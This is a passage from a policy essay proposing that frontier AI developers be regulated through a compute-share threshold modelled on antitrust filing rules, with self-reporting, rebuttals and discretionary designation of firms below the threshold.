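Self-reporting would transfer well from antitrust to AI because developers know how many chips they use and cloud companies can confirm much of what they report. Officials could also follow the annual indexing of the American filing thresholds by applying a published formula to the latest world total of computing power, without deciding each time how strict to be. The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a definition based on capabilities, partly because California's law requires only an annual reassessment of its terms. A capability test could supplement the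 computing share, but it might give developers a reason not to look closely for dangerous abilities.

Developers must be able to rebut the presumption because the central estimates are so close to the threshold. A developer might show that it uses many of its chips to recommend videos, or that it has contracted to transfer them to a rival within months. About a third of the services that exceeded the Digital Markets Act's thresholds turned out not to be gateways, and an untested AI threshold could easily be wrong more often. The developer should keep making disclosures while officials consider its rebuttal, but heavier duties could wait for a decision. The public body should also publish each successful rebuttal, so that legislators can see whether the threshold needs to change.

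The power to designate companies below the threshold may be the most valuable feature. It would let officials consider Anthropic's revenue and capability scores even if its computing share stayed just under 10 percent, or examine a company that had found a much more efficient way to train models. But officials have to choose to use it, and European officials took more than two years to open their investigation of cloud services. The law could reduce the risk of delay or inaction by requiring officials to decide each year, with published reasons, whether to designate each developer that leads in revenue or public capability tests but falls below the computing threshold.
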